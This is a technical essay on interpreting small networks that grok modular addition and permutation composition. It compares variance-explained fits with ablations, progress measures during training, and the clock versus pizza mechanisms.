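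The smaller margin accounts for most of the measured increase in loss. When Chughtai and colleagues used only the two characters as logits, the loss was about 7·10⁻⁷. For the averages to give this loss, one standard deviation must be about 7.5 logits. Removing the sign should then multiply the loss by about 150. The measured factor was 250, for logits that still contained the residual.

The residual also explains how a network can do worse than guessing. If only the sign were left in the logits, the loss would be between ln 60 (4.09) and ln 120 (4.79). The measured loss of 7.23 must therefore come from the remaining 15% of the variance, which gives some wrong candidates high logits once the standard character no longer outweighs it.

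In the standard neurons, the parts of the output that explain the most variance matter least for the answer. The network fails without the ρ(ab) part, which explains a small share of the variance, but still works without the ρ(a) and ρ(b) parts, which explain three quarters of it. This applies only to the neurons' outputs, because if ρ(a) and ρ(b) were missing from the inputs, the neurons would have nothing to multiply.

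A neuron's activity can also vary a lot without affecting the output if its outgoing weights are close to zero. In the reference network of *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which has two hidden layers and adds modulo 31, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first layer had outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average size.

The same mismatch occurs in networks with no Fourier structure. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that has to report two yes-or-no features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The last layer does the same job for both features. Yet in the layer before it, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only around 5%, so PCA would find mostly the easy feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) defines a feature's computational role separately from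 its variance explained, so the two need not agree. The computational role is what the feature contributes to the desired output once the network has computed it. The variance explained is the R² of a linear regression from the feature's values to the network's activations.

### Reading ratios between tiny losses

The five cosines lowered the adder's loss by 80%, from 2.4·10⁻⁷ to 4.7·10⁻⁸, but this corresponds to an increase of only about 1.6 in the margin, the gap between the correct answer's logit and its closest rival's. When the network is nearly certain, the loss is approximately the sum of exp(−gap) over the closest rivals, so dividing the loss by 5 adds ln 5 to the margin. With one close rival, the margin would go from about 15.2 to about 16.9. Multiplying every logit by 1.11 would have the same effect on the loss without changing the FVE or any answer.

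Removing the skip connection around the neurons nearly quadrupled the loss, but Nanda and colleagues ignore this because the starting loss was so small. It would be inconsistent to dismiss that increase but treat a fivefold fall as strong confirmation. Both changes correspond to shifts of one or two logits in a margin of about 15. A rise from 2.4·10⁻⁷ to 5.27 is different, because it requires the margin to disappear on many inputs.

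One likely reason that removing the residual helps is that the residual raises the margin for some inputs and lowers it for others, and lowering the margin increases the loss more than raising it by the same amount reduces the loss. If the residual adds 2 to the margin on half the inputs and subtracts 2 on the other half, the average margin stays the same, but the average loss is multiplied by (e² + e⁻²)/2, or 3.8. Random variation in the margin with a standard deviation of 1.8 logits would account for the whole improvement from the five cosines. The residual may also contain remnants of memorised answers, which wouldn't help on the test pairs. Least squares can't have made the logits larger overall, because the fitted part has only 95% of the original variance.

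In their paper on S₅, Chughtai and colleagues describe changes in loss loosely. They write that using only the two-character approximation of the logits lowers the test loss by 70%, and then that removing the remaining 15% of the logits doesn't change the loss. These are nearly the same operation, since removing the rest leaves only the approximation. Similarly, they report no change when they remove everything except ρ(ab) from the neurons, but a 70% fall when they replace the neurons with the entries of ρ(ab). They may mean only that the loss didn't get worse. A 70% fall is a gain of 1.2 logits in the margin, so either result supports the conclusion that the network doesn't need the residual. But the loss can't literally have stayed the same under one operation and fallen by 70% under the other unless the operations differ in a way the paper doesn't describe.

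Accuracy is harder to misread, and a low average loss guarantees high accuracy. When a network picks the wrong answer, it gives the right one a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that input is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The share of wrong answers therefore can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.69. Fuentes and colleagues rechecked the public version of the adder and found that it solves all 12,769 pairs with an average loss of 2.4·10⁻⁷. The loss alone is enough to prove that every answer is right, because one wrong answer would raise the average to at least 5.4·10⁻⁵.

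Without the sign character, the S₅ network has a loss of 0.0006, so by the same bound at most 0.09% of its answers can be wrong. The sign character accounts for a quarter of the variance in the logits, but removing it lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

When the average loss is higher, the loss on individual inputs can vary more. An average loss of 1 could mean that the network gives the right answer a probability of 37% on every input, or that it is confidently wrong on one input in 15 and nearly perfect on the rest. The margins on individual inputs would distinguish these cases, but they need not follow other measures of how well a network matches its description. Fuentes and colleagues compared margins with their measure of how far the network's internal map departs from ideal multiplication, using 8,939 unseen pairs shortly before the network generalised. The rank correlation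 stayed between -0.026 and 0.026.

### High scores and high restricted losses

The results so far might suggest that a high FVE is at least a safe sign, since the network with 95% of its variance explained works well on the described part alone. The other networks of Chughtai and colleagues contradict this. Here are some of the 56 runs:

| Network | Key irreps | Variance of the logits explained | Test loss | Restricted loss |
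|---|---|---|---|---|
| modulo 118, transformer | sign and 2 frequencies | 97.3% | 1.6·10⁻⁷ | 1.01 |
| modulo 118, transformer | 4 frequencies | 98.6% | 1.7·10⁻⁷ | 0.0032 |
| modulo 113, without attention | 15 frequencies | 92.7% | 2.5·10⁻⁵ | 0.0083 |
| modulo 113, without attention | 11 frequencies | 98.1% | 5.9·10⁻⁶ | 2.0·10⁻⁶ |
| permutations of five, transformer | sign and standard | 59.1% | 9.4·10⁻⁸ | 1.7·10⁻¹¹ |
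| permutations of six, transformer | one five-dimensional irrep | 44.5% | 2.3·10⁻⁶ | 4.9·10⁻¹⁶ |

(An even modulus such as 118 has a sign irrep too, +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones.)

The 16 networks for modular addition have the best fits, with 92.7% to 98.6% of the variance in their logits explained. Restricting them to the described components raised the loss in 14 of the 16, usually by a factor of hundreds or more. For the 40 networks trained on other groups, the characters explain 25.2% to 84.8% of the variance, but the restriction raised the loss in only six. Across these groups, a higher fraction of variance explained went with a worse result on this test of sufficiency.

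Restricting the networks does affect performance on the cyclic groups, although Chughtai and colleagues summarise their table by saying that it does not. The most extreme average is for the transformers that add modulo 118, whose loss rises from 1.7·10⁻⁷ to 0.255. That average is misleading, because nearly all of it comes from one run with a restricted loss of 1.01. The other three runs have restricted losses between 0.0016 and 0.0032, so by the bound above they still answer at least 99.5% of the inputs correctly. The transformers for p = 113 have an average restricted loss of 0.021, which guarantees about 97% accuracy. In nearly all the runs, then, the described components are enough to get almost every answer right, but not to match the extreme certainty of the complete network.

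The run with a restricted loss of 1.01 is a real failure, and a calculation suggests one reason. The run uses the frequencies 17 and 29 and the sign. At a candidate 28 places from the right answer, the two waves have the values 0.977 and 0.735, while both are 1 at the right answer. The sign is the same for both candidates because 28 is even. If the waves have equal weights, the gap between the two candidates is less than 0.3 standard deviations of the described logits. The residual has 2.7% of the variance, so its typical size is 0.16 standard deviations, more than half the gap. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, five waves of equal weight would put the closest rival 1.5 standard deviations behind, and a residual of 5% is small by comparison. In the S₅ network the gap is 2.3 standard deviations, which leaves room for an even larger residual. How much a given FVE means for the answers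 therefore depends on the size of the residual relative to the gap between the right answer and its closest rival, not relative to the logits as a whole.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because networks with 10 to 15 frequencies also got worse, and they should have comfortable margins. Of the eight cyclic networks without attention, two have restricted losses below 4·10⁻⁶ and the other six have restricted losses between 0.0029 and 0.0098. This gap might mean that the six networks, when restricted, fail badly on a few input pairs and do well on the others. The accuracy of the restricted networks would help settle this, but the tables contain only average losses.

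The results also conflict with those of Nanda and colleagues, whose five transformers all improved under restriction, though they had nearly the same design and the same modulus of 113. The two papers define restriction differently. Nanda and colleagues restrict the logits and keep the constant term, while Chughtai and colleagues restrict the neurons and keep only the terms in ρ(ab). The choice between logits and neurons is probably not enough to explain the conflict, because Nanda and colleagues also restricted the neurons of their main network, and its loss fell. The missing constant term could be part of the explanation, but this is a guess.

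### Two different questions

Both papers present ablations as a separate line of evidence, and their own tables supply most of the evidence against relying on variance, so it would be unfair to conclude that their authors mistook variance for importance. The FVE measures how well a formula reproduces a network's output, while an ablation tests whether the network needs a component to do its task, so the two results can differ without either being wrong. For instance, a fit in *Grokking Can Be Steered* explains only 57% of the variance in the logits but still picks the right answer for every held-out pair.

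Chughtai and colleagues defend their low scores along these lines. They argue that the output weights inevitably pick up some by-products of using ReLUs to multiply matrices, so they regard the unexplained variance as a side effect of the architecture and not as evidence against their account. For S₅, the restricted losses support them as far as the task is concerned. But if the formula fails to explain 41% of the variance in a network's logits, it describes those logits poorly, whatever the loss. Stander and colleagues tested their rival mechanism by intervening on cosets.

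Variance also has an advantage over losses because it reflects structure that never changes an answer, such as the false peaks at 2a and 2b in the idealised network of He and colleagues. Accuracy alone would give no reason to suspect that these peaks exist.

Shares of variance also add up, but the effects of ablations usually don't. In the example with p = 5, removing the first wave raises the loss by 0.80 and removing the second raises it by 0.19, but removing both raises it by 1.56. Each wave partly compensates for the loss of the other, so more than a third of the total effect appears only when both are removed, and there is no obvious way to divide that part between them.

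## How do the measures change while a network is trained?

The scores and losses so far describe finished networks, but researchers can also calculate them from copies of the weights saved during training. They do this because a grokking network's test accuracy stays low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) and then jumps, which makes it a poor guide to progress. A measure that changed earlier would show whether the network was making progress before the jump, and might give warning of it. Nanda and colleagues adopt the term "hidden progress measure" for a metric that precedes a transition, is causally linked to it and varies more smoothly. They became interested in such measures because larger models' abilities, including unwanted ones, can appear abruptly.

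### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues trained their adder for 40,000 epochs. They followed its restricted loss, which keeps only the key frequencies, and its excluded loss, which removes them and uses the training pairs. The curves divide the training into three phases, after which little changes:

| Measure | Memorisation (to epoch 1,400) | Circuit formation (to 9,400) | Cleanup (to 14,000) |
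|---|---|---|---|
| test loss | high | high | drops suddenly |
| restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |

In the first phase, excluded loss falls along with the training loss. The network is memorising its training pairs and doesn't yet depend on the key frequencies.

During circuit formation, the training and test losses hardly move, but excluded loss rises, which shows that the network increasingly relies on the key frequencies for answers it previously produced from memory. By epoch 9,400 the network has already formed its addition circuit, but test loss is still high because memorisation adds noise to the logits for unseen pairs.

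Cleanup removes this noise. The Fourier algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so weight decay favours it and gradually removes the table. The sum of the squared weights falls during circuit formation and drops sharply during cleanup. Weaker weight decay delayed grokking, and without regularisation the networks didn't grok. With four other random seeds, memorisation also ended at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

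Nanda and colleagues also measured how unevenly the weights are distributed over the frequencies, using the Gini coefficient. If x₁ to xₙ are the sizes of the n frequencies, sorted from smallest to largest, then

Gini = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all the frequencies are equally strong. When m of the n frequencies are equally strong and the rest are zero, it is 1 − m/n, or 0.91 for five frequencies out of 56. For both the embedding and the neuron-to-logit map, the coefficient stayed fairly flat during memorisation and rose sharply during cleanup, at about the same time as test accuracy. It is therefore less useful as an early sign than restricted loss. The leftover memorised weights affect the Gini coefficient, but restricted loss excludes them and so can detect the adder while they are still present.

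### An early sign of the wrong thing

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on their S₅ network and found the same three phases, though with some overlap. Excluded loss fell during memorisation and then rose through both later phases. Restricted loss had started to fall by the end of circuit formation, before test accuracy rose.

They also plotted the logit similarity of each irrep over training. Of the two key characters, the sign character appeared around epoch 250 and the standard character only around epoch 50,000. The sign character alone could not have shown that the network would learn to multiply, because it leaves 60 candidates tied for the top score.

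Across 50 random seeds, the sign irrep consistently appeared first, but the others did not follow in strict order of dimension. In one separate run, the network grokked in two steps because it learned different irreps at different times, so accuracy can jump more than once during training.

### Other measures of concentration

Restricted and excluded loss require a list of key frequencies, which is hard to draw up when nobody knows the algorithm. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed two measures that need only a Fourier transform of the weights. They trained one-layer transformers with p = 97 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and polynomials such as ab + b.

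Fourier frequency density (FFD) is the share of components that are more than half as strong as the strongest. Let Cₖ be the size of the cosine part of a weight matrix at frequency k, Sₖ the size of its sine part, and K the number of frequencies, here 48. Then

FFD = (number of k with Cₖ > ½ max C + number of k with Sₖ > ½ max S) / 2K

The Fourier coefficient ratio (FCR) measures how evenly each frequency is divided between its cosine and its sine:

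FCR = (1/K) Σₖ min(Cₖ/Sₖ, Sₖ/Cₖ)

The measure is 1 if the two parts are equally strong everywhere and close to 0 if one of them dominates. Its weakness is that it gives all frequencies equal weight in the average. In an adder with five key frequencies, 43 of the 48 terms would describe frequencies the network doesn't use.

In the embeddings, the density fell for addition and subtraction while the ratio stayed high. For multiplication, the density stayed at 1.0 and the ratio fell. Both fell for ab + b. For a² + ab + b², which the transformer failed to learn, the density didn't change. Furuta and colleagues note that whichever measure changed reached its turning point at almost the same time as accuracy levelled off. These measures therefore also gave little or no warning, and using them requires knowing in advance which of the two to watch.

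A multiplication network can have a density of 1.0 and still have sparse structure in another basis. *The Discrete-Log Clock* found four strong frequencies in a multiplication network after replacing each number by an exponent. By a classical theorem on Gauss sums, a cosine and sine pair over the exponents has the same total strength at every ordinary frequency, which is compatible with a density of 1.0. The coefficient ratio can fall because waves with an even frequency over the exponents contain only ordinary cosines, and those with an odd frequency contain only sines. So the embeddings that Furuta and colleagues measured may have been sparse in a basis that they didn't use.

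He and colleagues measure concentration separately for each neuron, with the inverse participation ratio (IPR):

IPR = Σᵢ xᵢ⁴ / (Σᵢ xᵢ²)²

Here the xᵢ are the neuron's Fourier coefficients. The ratio is 1 if only one coefficient is non-zero and 1/m if m of them are equally large. The average over neurons can't show whether different neurons have different frequencies. Their network with p = 23 has single-frequency neurons that together cover all 11 frequencies, so its average IPR is high, but a Gini coefficient for the whole weight matrix would be close to 0.

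The invented examples below show how much the three measures differ for the same 56 sizes. For the frequency density, the cosine and sine parts are equally strong.

| Sizes of the 56 frequencies | Gini | FFD | IPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| all equal | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| five at 1, the rest at 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| five at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| one at 1, four at 0.45, the rest at 0 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

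Going from the second row to the third is a crude model of cleanup. The Gini coefficient rises steeply, but the frequency density doesn't change because 0.3 was already below its threshold. In the last row, the density counts only one frequency because the other four are just under half as strong.

He and colleagues also divide grokking into three stages, but with different boundaries. The first stage is memorisation. In the second, weight decay removes the weaker frequencies from each neuron and the test loss drops sharply. In the third, which starts at about step 10,000, weight decay slowly pushes test accuracy towards 100%. The weights keep growing during the second stage, whereas in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied they were already shrinking before the jump. Shrinking weights are therefore not a reliable sign that a network is about to generalise.

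### Features that change while the loss stays flat

The Fourier fraction used by Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measures something else, namely how far the neurons depend on the sum a+b. It takes the p pairs that share a sum s and averages each neuron's activation h over them, which gives h̄(s). With m for the neuron's mean over all pairs,

Fourier fraction = Σ p Σₛ (h̄(s) − m)² / Σ Σₐ,ᵦ (h(a,b) − m)²

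where the outer sums run over the neurons. The measure needs no list of key frequencies, but it ignores the output weights, so a network with a high fraction may still give wrong answers. It can also rise simply because the rest of the activity shrinks.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan asked whether a network's features can improve while its training loss stays flat at a positive value. This is possible because a network can classify every training pair correctly without being confident. They used a training rule whose steps have a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights keep changing even when the loss is flat.

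In their main experiment, they trained 20 networks with one hidden layer and p = 31 on 80% of the pairs. Before training, they chose the window between updates 4,500 and 12,000. Throughout this window, all 20 networks classified every training pair correctly, and the training loss stayed near 1.5, varying by less than 8%. Meanwhile, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02, slightly below the chance level, to 0.12.

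They also tested at intervals whether the neurons already contained enough information to add. They fitted a new output layer to the neurons, using only the training pairs, by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. This refitted layer was 90% accurate on unseen pairs by update 6,500 in every run, whereas the networks themselves needed between 9,631 and 11,665 updates. The neurons therefore held the necessary information well before the network's own output layer used it properly.

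This early sign did not appear in one-block transformers with p = 113. In all ten runs, the refitted layer reached 50% accuracy later than the network, by a median of 1,200 updates. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan attribute the delay to the refit giving equal weight to all 56 frequencies, when the transformer carried only 7 to 13 of them at that point. The Fourier fraction still rose by about 0.8 while the training loss went up.

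The flat loss depends on careful tuning. Networks with three to five hidden layers met a strict joint criterion in 117 of 120 runs at p = 31, but the same settings failed completely at p = 23. Two theorems prove that flat loss and late generalisation can occur together, but only from specially constructed starting weights. The first requires more than 515,000 neurons at p = 101, the smallest prime it covers. In the second, accuracy on unseen pairs rises from zero to nearly 100% while the Fourier fraction never exceeds the order of 1/p, so a network can generalise even when its Fourier fraction is low.

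### Curves drawn with hindsight

A serious objection to using restricted and excluded loss as early signs is that Nanda and colleagues read the key frequencies from the finished network and then went back to calculate the curves. The frequencies change with the random seed, so nobody could have known at epoch 5,000 which five to keep. The curves help explain how the network came to generalise, but they could not have been used to forecast it. Nanda and colleagues concede part of this, writing that they have no general criterion for predicting when the transition will happen.

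They do suggest calculating the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and taking the largest, which requires no knowledge of the finished network. They report broadly similar curves. In the transformers of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, logits restricted to the eight frequencies with the most energy on the training pairs reached 50% accuracy on unseen pairs roughly 700 updates before the full logits did. This method also requires no knowledge of the finished network, though the lead is short in runs of 9,300 to 14,000 updates.

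One could also try to predict the frequencies from the starting weights. He and colleagues found that the frequency that comes to dominate a neuron tends to start with a large magnitude and an output phase close to twice its input phase. Their analysis assumes squaring neurons, small starting weights and training on every pair. Under those conditions, one could identify the likely dominant frequencies before training, but this would not predict the epoch at which a network trained on only some of the pairs would start to generalise.

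### Computing the destination before training

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) answer the objection more directly. They use only the group's multiplication table to calculate the subspace where a network's embeddings should end up, and describe the delay before grokking as a search for that subspace.

Like Chughtai and colleagues, they split an embedding into parts that belong to different irreps. For an irrep of S₅ with dimension d and character χ, the matrix

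P = (d/120) Σ_g χ(g)R(g)

extracts the corresponding part, where R(g) is the matrix that moves the entry for x to the position of gx. The result lies in a space of d² dimensions. A "right subspace" is the complete space of a set of irreps that together distinguish all the group elements. Jeong and colleagues prove that every projection that respects the symmetry of the task from both sides is a sum of such matrices P. For S₅, the smallest right subspaces have 16 of the 120 dimensions, and there are two of them, one for each four-dimensional irrep.

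They call the destination "essentially unique", but whether it is depends heavily on the group. For addition modulo 113, each of the 56 frequencies distinguishes all the numbers by itself, so 56 subspaces tie for smallest. The theory therefore can't predict which frequencies a network will use, and computing the restricted loss requires knowing them. Even for S₅, the broader definition allows all 62 selections of irreps that could solve the task.

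Jeong and colleagues first tested the idea by forcing the embeddings into a smallest right subspace. The median step at which S₅ networks reached 95% test accuracy fell from 64,050 to 150. The delay also shrank sharply on twelve groups with up to 720 elements and in transformers with one to twelve layers.

They then changed only the starting weights. The alignment α₀ is the share of the embedding's squared size that lies in the right subspace at the start, about 16/120 = 0.133 for random weights. Of five formulas chosen beforehand, the one that best fitted the grokking step was

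step = t₀ + C · α₀^(−q)

with fitted constants t₀, C and q. With q at about 3.2, doubling the alignment makes the search roughly nine times shorter. Rotating the starting weights towards a random subspace of the same size had no effect. When they fitted the formula only to networks with raised alignment, it predicted a median of 63,158 steps for ordinary networks, an error of 1.4%.

That accuracy is impressive, but the formula predicts only a median. The 20 ordinary networks all started near the same alignment, so the formula gives them nearly the same prediction, yet they grokked anywhere between step 27,600 and step 160,500. Even the median is less stable than the small error suggests, since it ranged from about 73,000 to 85,000 steps across five other random choices of training pairs. On a second set of seeds, the exponent q was 4.4.

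Jeong and colleagues also predicted a ceiling on the accuracy of networks that can't reach a right subspace. If the embeddings contain only the sign, for example, accuracy can't exceed 1/60. They calculated ceilings for 163 combinations of group, task and forbidden irreps, covering multiplication and three related tasks, and the networks' accuracies were within 3% of them on average. They acknowledge that this confirms the calculation more than the search theory, because the ceiling applies to any network that can't tell certain inputs apart.

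Ordinary runs give better evidence. At step 10,000, long after memorisation, the sign irrep accounted for 96% of the part of the logits that follows the group's structure. The same four-dimensional irrep then overtook it in all 20 runs, shortly before test accuracy finished its jump. Rotating the embeddings towards the right subspace at step 5,000 cut the delay by a factor of 2.2, so alignment affects the timing.

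One can therefore track alignment during training without knowing the finished network, but generalisation does not begin at a fixed alignment value. Median alignment was 0.545 when the networks grokked and 0.905 at the end of training, yet eight of the 20 networks finished between 0.33 and 0.58 and still generalised fully. The calculation also requires inputs that show the group elements directly. When the inputs first pass through an ordinary encoder, the computed subspace is no better than a random one of the same size.

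## Can the score tell which mechanism a network uses?

Even when a few frequencies or irreps account for most of a network's output, the network may not compute with them. The fit describes only the final logits, and different computations can produce the same logits.

Suppose a network that adds modulo p has logits that depend only on d = a+b−c and are equal for candidates equally far to either side of the right answer. The logits are then an even function of d, so F(d) = F(−d), and every even function on p points is exactly a constant plus a weighted sum of cosines. Likewise, the characters of S₅ can reproduce any function of abc⁻¹ that depends only on its cycle type. A perfect fit with all the cosines or characters therefore shows that the logit table has the corresponding symmetry. A good fit with only a few of them shows that the table is also sparse in that basis. Neither result depends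 on how the network computed the table.

A procedure can score highly without using sines or cosines. Suppose it finds a+b mod 113 by counting, then gives each candidate a logit of minus its distance from the answer, in steps around the circle. These logits form a triangular wave in d, and a single cosine explains 96/π⁴ of its variance, or about 98.6%. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, five cosines explain only 95% of the variance.

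Trained networks are unlikely to count like this, but researchers have described rival mechanisms for both modular addition and permutations, and these are also hard to distinguish by their scores.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. They call the Fourier algorithm the clock, because it adds the angles of two points on a circle. The clock requires multiplication, which attention can do. They also trained a transformer with constant attention, so that it could only add the two embeddings and pass the sum to its ReLU neurons. This transformer also learned the task, by a method they call the pizza.

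The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two points on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. If both inputs are 8, the midpoint is at 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each sum modulo 12 has its own line through the centre, so the line determines the answer.

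In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The line's direction is half the sum of the two angles. The factor in front gives the midpoint's distance from the centre, and its sign gives the side. Absolute values remove the sign. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, the expression

½|cos(wa) + cos(wb)| − ½|sin(wa) + sin(wb)|

is close to |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b)), and a similar expression gives the sine. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The last step, scoring the candidates, is the same as in the clock. For one frequency, the logits are

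clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

For any single pair of inputs, the pizza's logits are an exact cosine, like the clock's, but usually smaller. They are smallest when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 5 and 11 add to 4, and 6 and 12 add to 6, but both midpoints are at the centre, so the pizza's logits don't distinguish the two sums. With an odd p, no two points are exactly opposite, though some come close. Networks reduce the problem by using several frequencies, because inputs nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the pizza network's embedding, it reached 32.8% accuracy, and with three circles it reached 91.4%. Their clock network reached 100% with three circles.

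They also varied the strength of the attention between the two extremes. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock and those with weak attention the pizza, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Many networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had clearly circular embeddings, and the share was 12% or less for transformers with two to four layers.

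### The clock formula explains 81% of a pizza

How well would plain cosines fit a pizza network? Write f for the cosine, E for the pizza's extra factor, and L = E·f for the logits. The best fit explains r² = (ΣLf)²/(ΣL²·Σf²) of the variance. For every pair of inputs, f² averages ½ over the candidates, so the cosines drop out and leave

r² = (mean of E)² / (mean of E²)

The mean of |cos| over a full cycle is 2/π, and the mean of cos² is ½. The clock formula therefore explains

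(2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² = 0.81

of the variance in a pizza's logits. The result is the same for any number of frequencies, because waves of different frequencies are orthogonal. It also works in reverse, since a correlation is symmetric, so the pizza formula explains 81% of a clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* checked this on artificial logit tables and measured 0.81 in both directions.

Someone who expected the network to use a clock mechanism could easily take the unexplained 19% for noise, because several of Nanda and colleagues' fits also scored 81% or lower.

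Zhong and colleagues fitted both formulas to the pizza network itself, after reducing its embedding to one circle at a time. For each of the three circles, the pizza formula explained 99.2% or 99.3% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula explained 75.4% to 75.6%. The clock figure is below 81% partly because they scaled the logits and the formula to equal variance before comparing them. If they fitted no weight afterwards, the FVE is 2r − 1 instead of r², where r is the correlation between the logits and the formula, and an ideal pizza would score 80% on the clock formula instead of 81%. The other 5 percentage points are consistent with the pizza account because, given the correlation between the two formulas, a table that fits the pizza formula at 99.2% can score anywhere from 71% to 87% on the clock formula.

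A high enough clock score rules out a pure pizza. If some of a network's frequencies are clocks and the others are pizzas, the fit misses 19% of the variance in each pizza frequency. A total score of 95% then means that the pizzas account for at most about a quarter of the variance. In the transformer with p = 113, none of the frequencies is a pure pizza, because a plain wave explained at least 93.2% of the variance in each of the ten weighted sums of neurons, compared with the 81% expected for a pizza.

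### Two ways to separate them

The simplest remedy is to fit both formulas together and measure how much the second one adds. Adding terms from the rival pizza account to the plain cosines raises the FVE by 0.19 for an artificial pizza table. In the fits from *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the pizza terms added at most 0.0012.

Zhong and colleagues designed another test that uses only the logits of the correct answers, which should depend on the difference a−b in a pizza network. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is the standard deviation of the correct logits at each difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It was 0.17 for their pizza network, 0.85 for their clock network, and between 0.976 and 0.990 for the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. The measure is undefined for an ideal clock network, because all its correct logits are equal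 and the ratio is 0/0. In a real clock network, the correct logits vary only because the network is imperfect, so a high value means only that the imperfections don't depend on a−b.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* concludes from such tests that all its successful learning rules produce the same Fourier computation. But the plain cosines explained only 57% of the variance after ordinary training and 42% when every neuron got a learning signal of equal size, compared with 90% when a controller steered the output towards its target. In the first two cases, cosines fitted only to the training pairs still classified every held-out pair correctly, with an average margin between 6.1 and 6.8.

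The tests exclude the pizza formula as an explanation for the missing 43% and 58%, but they don't identify what does explain them. For ordinary training, the residuals of networks with different starting weights had a correlation of 0.235, which the paper treats as little evidence of a second computation that they all share. This seems a bit hasty, because the complete logit tables had a correlation of only 0.446, and nearly a quarter of that agreement came from the residuals if we weight each part by its variance. The networks shared their training pairs, so remnants of the same memorised answers might explain the overlap. That would fit the paper's conclusion but would need a separate test.

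### Pizza neurons with clock logits

A network can also have the clock's logits while its neurons work like a pizza's. Suppose that a neuron receives cos(wa+φ) from one input and cos(wb+ψ) from the other, where the phases φ and ψ shift the two waves. The sum is

2 cos((w(a−b)+φ−ψ)/2) · cos((w(a+b)+φ+ψ)/2)

If the neuron takes the absolute value of this sum, its activity contains the pizza factor |cos((w(a−b)+φ−ψ)/2)|. When both inputs share one embedding, φ equals ψ, so every neuron at that frequency responds weakly to the same pairs. With separate weights for the two inputs, the differences φ−ψ can be spread evenly around the circle, so each neuron responds weakly to different pairs. Averaging over the neurons then turns the factor into a constant, and the logits become plain cosines even though every neuron takes the absolute value of a sum. ReLU neurons give the same result because the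 linear half of the ReLU cancels when the phases are spread evenly.

The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* have separate weights for the two inputs and no attention. Their first-layer neurons can only add the inputs and apply a ReLU, which is how the pizza works. The tests therefore show that the pizza's output pattern is absent, but not that the network multiplies waves as the clock does. This distinction arises partly because Zhong and colleagues define a pizza by its output pattern rather than by the circuit that produces it.

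Their own pizza network contains another way to hide the pattern. Its embedding has a second set of circles, which they call accompanying pizzas. Each has twice the frequency of a main circle, and contributes

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

to the logits. For inputs on opposite sides of the main circle, cos(w(a−b)) is close to −1, so this contribution favours the right answer just where the main pizza is weakest. In the trained network, the accompanying circles had little influence on the predictions. If a network gave them the best possible weight, about 0.42 times that of the main pizza, plain cosines would explain 98.9% of the variance instead of 81%. This too is a calculation and not a measurement, but it means that even a score in the high nineties doesn't guarantee a clock.

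Whether the clock and the pizza are different mechanisms depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm. In the pizza network of Zhong and colleagues, it found that a neuron with frequency 15 responds most strongly to numbers spaced about 59/15 ≈ 3.93 apart, so a neuron that responds strongly to *a* also responds to *a*+4 and *a*−4. The paper calls such a set of numbers an approximate coset, by analogy with cosets in group theory. Several groups of neurons with different spacings together narrow down the answer, much as knowing a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identifies it among 15 possibilities. A clock network showed the same pattern. If the paper is right, a good fit with a few frequencies would correctly identify the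 abstract algorithm but would not show how the neurons carry it out.

### A complete account that scores two thirds

So far, a high score has been compatible with the wrong mechanism. A low score can also go with a correct and complete account. In their theory of how networks learn group composition, He and colleagues predict that the logits of certain two-layer networks with squaring neurons are proportional to

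2·1(j = xy) + 1(j = x²) + 1(j = y²)

plus a constant. Here x and y are the inputs, j is the candidate, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For modular addition, xy means x+y and x² means 2x, so these are the same false peaks, half as high as the true one, that He and colleagues had derived in their earlier paper on modular addition.

For p = 5, the formula gives different logits to pairs with the same sum:

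| Inputs x, y | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 | j = 4 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 3 (or 3, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 4 (or 4, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| average of the five pairs | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The best approximation that depends only on x+y−j is the average over all pairs and candidates with the same value of x+y−j. Averaging spreads the false peaks into a constant and leaves only the true peak.

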